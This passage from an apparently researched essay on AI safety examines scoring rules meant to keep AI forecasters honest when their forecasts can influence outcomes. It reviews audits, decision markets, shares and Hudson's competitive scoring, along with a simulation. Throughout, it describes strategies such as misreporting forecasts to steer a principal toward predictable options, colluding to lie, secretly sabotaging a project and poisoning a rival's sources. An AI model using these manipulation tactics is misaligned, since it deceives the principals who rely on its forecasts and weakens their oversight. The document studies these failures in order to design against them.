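Adding an audit to a proper scoring rule reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example with a fixed point of 80% and a slope of 0.2, the highest-scoring report was 90%. Suppose the forecaster also expects an audit penalty of *k* times the squared distance between its report and 80%. By Chan's formula, the best report is then 83.8% if *k* is 1, 80.6% if *k* is 10 and 80.1% if *k* is 100. The best report never reaches 80%, because a very small misreport adds almost nothing to the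 penalty but still makes the event slightly easier to predict. Chan proves that some distortion remains under every strictly proper rule, however large the penalty, unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed salary instead of paying for accuracy. The forecaster then risks only the audit penalty, so it does best by reporting the original probability exactly.

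The audit is difficult because it has to compare the forecast with the true probability, and a principal who knew that probability wouldn't need the forecast. An auditor could instead check whether the forecaster reported what it believed, but a forecaster that did no research and honestly said 50% would pass. Chan acknowledges that the model assumes knowledge of the true probability, and says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. For a language model, the closest equivalent to seizing documents might be reading its written reasoning or monitoring its internal activity.

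Reporting the original probability can also mislead readers. In Chan's election model, if the favourite has a 90% chance of winning and the forecaster publishes that figure, overconfident supporters stay at home and the chance falls to about 64%. The forecaster passes the audit even though its forecast is now about 26 points too high.

### Forecasting the result of each option

A forecast usually changes an event by changing what somebody decides to do. The principal can therefore ask for a conditional prediction, a forecast of what would happen if the principal took a stated action. For example, a hospital would ask for a patient's chance of death with extra care and, separately, without it. The forecast can't influence either answer through the hospital's decision, because each question already specifies the decision.

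In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which use the same idea. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who must hire one of two software developers. For each developer, a separate market predicts whether they would finish on time if hired. The manager hires the developer with the better forecast and cancels all bets on the other.

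The forecaster can still gain by influencing the choice. In the earlier hospital example, the patient has a 90% chance of death without extra care and a 20% chance with it. An honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09 if the patient gets no extra care and 0.16 if the patient gets it, because 90% is closer to certainty than 20%. As Hudson points out, the forecaster therefore does best by honestly saying 90% for no extra care and falsely saying more than 90% for extra care. The hospital then withholds the care and never finds out that the second forecast was false.

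Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. The earlier example of two options with a 50% and a 25% chance of success is adapted from theirs. If the options are two projects and the principal uses the logarithmic rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the first project a 20% chance, the principal picks the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

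Their theorem covers a single forecaster, a principal who always takes the option that looks best, and any symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike. No such rule can ensure that the principal takes the best option. In the two-outcome example, for instance, an honest forecaster's expected score under any symmetric proper rule is lowest at 50%, so the forecaster always prefers the project with a 25% chance.

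### Choosing at random

The forecaster can lie about an option without penalty because it knows the principal won't choose it. Chen and colleagues remove this certainty by giving every option some chance of being chosen. They then divide the score by the chosen option's probability.

Suppose the principal chooses the better-looking project with probability 99% and the other project with probability 1%. A score on the less likely project is multiplied by 100 to make up for its rarity. The forecaster's expected penalty is therefore the sum of its penalties on both projects, whichever one the principal favours. With honest forecasts, the Brier penalties add up to 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. Saying 20% for the first project raises the total to 0.53, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying.

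Chen and colleagues also prove that the principal must give every option some chance of being selected, because no scoring rule can make honesty strictly better than lying about an option that has no chance.

Payments become very uneven when some options are rarely chosen. If the most a forecaster could earn on each option before the adjustment is £1,000 and the principal's budget is £50,000, every option needs at least a 2% chance of being chosen, so the budget can't cover more than 50 options. An AI in training would occasionally get an enormous score instead of a large payment, and Hudson notes that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used scoring rules of this general kind to train agents in a simulated decision market, where a bad choice harms nobody.

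A principal may also be unwilling to follow through. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to sometimes hire the slower developer isn't credible. For the hospital, a 1% chance of ignoring the better option causes as many deaths as hiding one forecast in a hundred did, about seven for every 1,000 patients who need extra care. The forecaster again has an incentive to lie if it expects the hospital to break its promise.

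### Selling the forecaster a share of the result

The impossibility theorem doesn't cover scoring rules that treat success and failure differently. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any rule that makes an expert both recommend the best option and predict its result honestly amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project.

Suppose a share pays 1 if the recommended project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The principal sells shares, or fractions of them, at a price that starts at zero and rises by 0.5 for each share bought. An expert who recommends the project with a 50% chance of success buys until the price reaches 0.5. It gets one share, which costs 0.25 in total and is worth 0.5 on average, for an expected profit of 0.25. If it recommended the project with a 25% chance, it would buy half a share, for an expected profit of only about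 0.06. So the expert recommends the better project, and the number of shares it buys shows how likely it thinks success is. With two outcomes, the expert's net payment exactly equals the Brier penalty plus a bonus of 1 for success.

Shares can reward only the recommendation and an accurate estimate of how much the principal will gain from it on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the principal can't reward accuracy about anything else, such as how much the result might vary, without distorting the recommendation. Suppose the best option has four equally likely outcomes and a bad option has one certain outcome. Under a quadratic score on the full forecast, an accurate forecast earns 0.25 for the best option and 1 for the bad one, so the expert would recommend the bad one.

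When there are several experts, the principal must not let them sell shares short. An expert who had sold short would profit if the project did badly, and so from a bad decision, like the employee who gains from sabotage.

Hudson objects that shares require the principal to specify its preferences, which is often difficult, and that the outcome might change those preferences or the principal's ability to report them. But the principal only has to value the one outcome that occurs, which may be easier than comparing whole sets of possible outcomes, as it would have to do if it chose by reading conditional predictions. The more serious problem for AI safety is that an AI with shares gains from the project's success however that success comes about. Rewarding it this way trains it to pursue the principal's goals, but the appeal of an oracle was that it had no goals of its own in the world.

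### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule but uses two or more forecasters. Each makes a conditional prediction for every option. After the principal takes option *a* and sees the outcome *o*, forecaster *i* gets

*S*ᵢ = *s*(*p*ᵢ, *o*) − average of *s*(*p*ⱼ, *o*) over the other forecasters,

where *s* is an ordinary proper scoring rule and *p*ᵢ is the forecaster's prediction for option *a*. The scores always add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses.

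A forecaster can't change the part of the formula that depends on its rivals' predictions, so for any given option it does best by predicting honestly. If all the forecasters know the same facts and report them honestly, each scores zero on average whichever option the principal takes. An option whose outcome is easier to predict raises every forecaster's accuracy by the same amount, and subtracting the rivals' scores cancels the gain.

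The principal also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. Hudson's main version uses an optimistic rule, in which the principal believes whichever forecast it would prefer to be true for each option. The table applies this rule to the two projects, using the logarithmic score. A forecaster who lies says the first project has a 20% chance of success instead of 50%, and both forecasters are honest about the second.

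| First forecaster | Second forecaster | Project taken | First one's expected score | Second one's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | First | 0 | 0 |
| Lies | Honest | First | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Lies | Lies | Second | 0 | 0 |

One forecaster alone can't steer the principal away from the better project, because the principal believes the other forecaster's report of 50%. If both lie, either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth instead. Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If both say the second project has a 60% chance, one of them can report the true 25% without changing the principal's choice, and gains 0.25.

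Hudson proves that these arguments work for any number of options and outcomes. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster could do better by changing only its own. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the option it would have chosen with full knowledge, and every forecast for that option is honest. The principal can read the forecasts and choose without putting its preferences in a formula. If its preferences meet a mild condition, a principal with two forecasters can also average their predictions instead of believing the more optimistic one.

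A second theorem shows that any symmetric rule that gives these incentives for every possible set of preferences must be a proper score minus the average of the rivals' scores, plus, at most, a term that the forecaster can't influence. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. A bonus for success and a payment in shares don't contradict the theorem, since neither is symmetric.

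### Options nobody takes, and vague options

Forecasters have no reason to lie about options the principal rejects, but only a weak reason to be accurate about them. If one forecaster is wildly wrong about a rejected option, a rival can sometimes profit by making that option look attractive enough for the principal to take it. To get honest forecasts for several options, the principal can choose at random among those it finds acceptable. Hudson proves that, under some conditions on how the principal randomises, it never has to risk choosing a terrible option. Under the method of Chen and colleagues, even terrible options needed some chance of selection.

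A vague option lets the forecast influence the result. Hudson's example is a diner who asks which restaurant to choose but not which dish to order. A forecaster could steer the diner to a cheap dish by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal. Specifying every dish solves this but creates a huge number of options. The diner can search them by repeatedly comparing one half with the other and keeping the better half, so 1,024 meals take only ten comparisons. Hudson proves that the forecasters remain honest throughout the search.

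In a bank run, the newspaper can't specify how each of thousands of depositors will react to a forecast. It could still use competitive scoring by publishing one forecaster's number and secretly asking a second forecaster how likely a run is now. If the first says 100%, the chance of a run becomes 94.6%, and the second can say 94.6% and beat the first by about 0.006 under the quadratic rule. The first can avoid losing only by giving a fixed point. But it scores zero at all three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%, so it has no reason to favour 10%, where the bank is most likely to survive.

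### What happened in a small simulation

Hudson tested competitive scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Eight further variables described the situation, and a neural network with random weights determined the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences usually took the actions that looked best. To make manipulation easy to learn, Hudson let each training update account for how the forecast changed the principal's choice.

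In the first experiment, one group of models trained on the ordinary logarithmic score. These models became the most accurate about the action the principal took, because they steered the principal towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's satisfaction with the results levelled off early. The more inaccurate a model's forecast for an action became, the more the model gained by steering the principal away from it.

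Two other groups trained on the competitive score. Models in one group competed against a frozen copy that made identical predictions. In the other, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, produced two slightly different predictions from the same model. In both groups, accuracy across all the actions and the principal's results kept improving.

The second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Training them against identical copies worked about as well as the stop-gradient described earlier, which keeps the updates from accounting for the principal's choice. This follows from the formula, because when the predictions are identical, the difference in scores is zero for every action. A model then gains nothing by changing the principal's choice, so the updates don't account for it. Competition between slightly different predictions removed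 the manipulation faster and more completely. Hudson suspects that when two models' predictions for an action differ, the more accurate model gains from having the principal take that action, which brings neglected actions back into use.

The results barely changed when Hudson used the Brier score, more than two forecasters, averaged forecasts, or models first trained on historical data. They are good evidence that gradient descent can learn from the competitive score, but they don't show how a language model would behave when it can reason about its rival.

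### Collusion and unequal knowledge

Two forecasters can't both raise their scores by colluding, because the scores always sum to zero. But they can lie together without lowering either score, as the last row of the table shows. If earlier training had left both with a preference for easy questions, they could agree to persuade the principal to reject the better project. Each could gain 0.22 by breaking the agreement, so the principal has to rely on them caring more about the score than about what they get by colluding.

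Using two copies of one model makes this less reliable. If a copy assumes that the other will always make the same prediction, it expects a score of zero whatever it reports, so competition gives it no reason to be accurate. The theorem requires each forecaster to treat its rival's report as fixed, as the causal oracles in the previous section would.

Competition between different models avoids this problem but creates another. The proof assumes that all the models know the true probabilities, and when one doesn't, a better-informed rival can gain by steering the principal towards whatever that model understands least. Suppose one forecaster knows the two projects' chances, the other forecasts 50% for everything, and the principal averages their forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the principal takes the first project and both forecasters score zero. If it instead forecasts 20%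 for the first project, the averages are 35% and 37.5%, so the principal takes the second project and the informed forecaster beats its rival by 0.13.

Smaller differences in knowledge create smaller incentives of this kind. The predictions in Hudson's simulation differed slightly without leading to dishonesty, but they came from the same network. Hudson lists extending the theorem to forecasters with private information as future work. This is difficult partly because the principal's choice depends on all the forecasts, so a forecaster who learns which option the principal took also learns something about what its rivals know.

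### Acting outside the forecast

Competitive scoring also doesn't protect against an agent that can secretly change the event. Suppose two agents both think that a software project has a 60% chance of finishing on time, and one of them can edit the code. If a principal scored that agent alone under the quadratic rule, making the project late and predicting the delay with certainty would raise its expected score from 0.52 to 1, a gain of 0.48. Under competitive scoring, the saboteur scores 1 and its rival scores 0.28, so the saboteur gains the difference, 0.72.

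The incentive is larger because the saboteur now also profits from its rival's mistake. The bettors who profited from altered temperature readings were in a similar position, since a bet pays most when others consider the outcome unlikely. If the rival foresaw the sabotage, both would predict the delay and the saboteur would gain nothing. The subtraction therefore removes the reward for influence only when rivals can predict that influence as well as the forecaster can.

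A forecaster can also gain by making its rival less accurate, for example by planting false information in documents the rival will read. Scoring a forecaster alone doesn't create this incentive, but when forecasters compete, the principal has to keep them from tampering with each other's sources.

The principal could discourage the sabotage by adding a bonus for finishing on time. An agent that makes the project late gives up a 60% chance of the bonus, so a bonus of 1.2 cancels the 0.72 gain from sabotage. But the scores would no longer be symmetric or add up to zero. The principal would again have to write down what it wants, and the agent would gain from any method of finishing on time, including switching off the tests.
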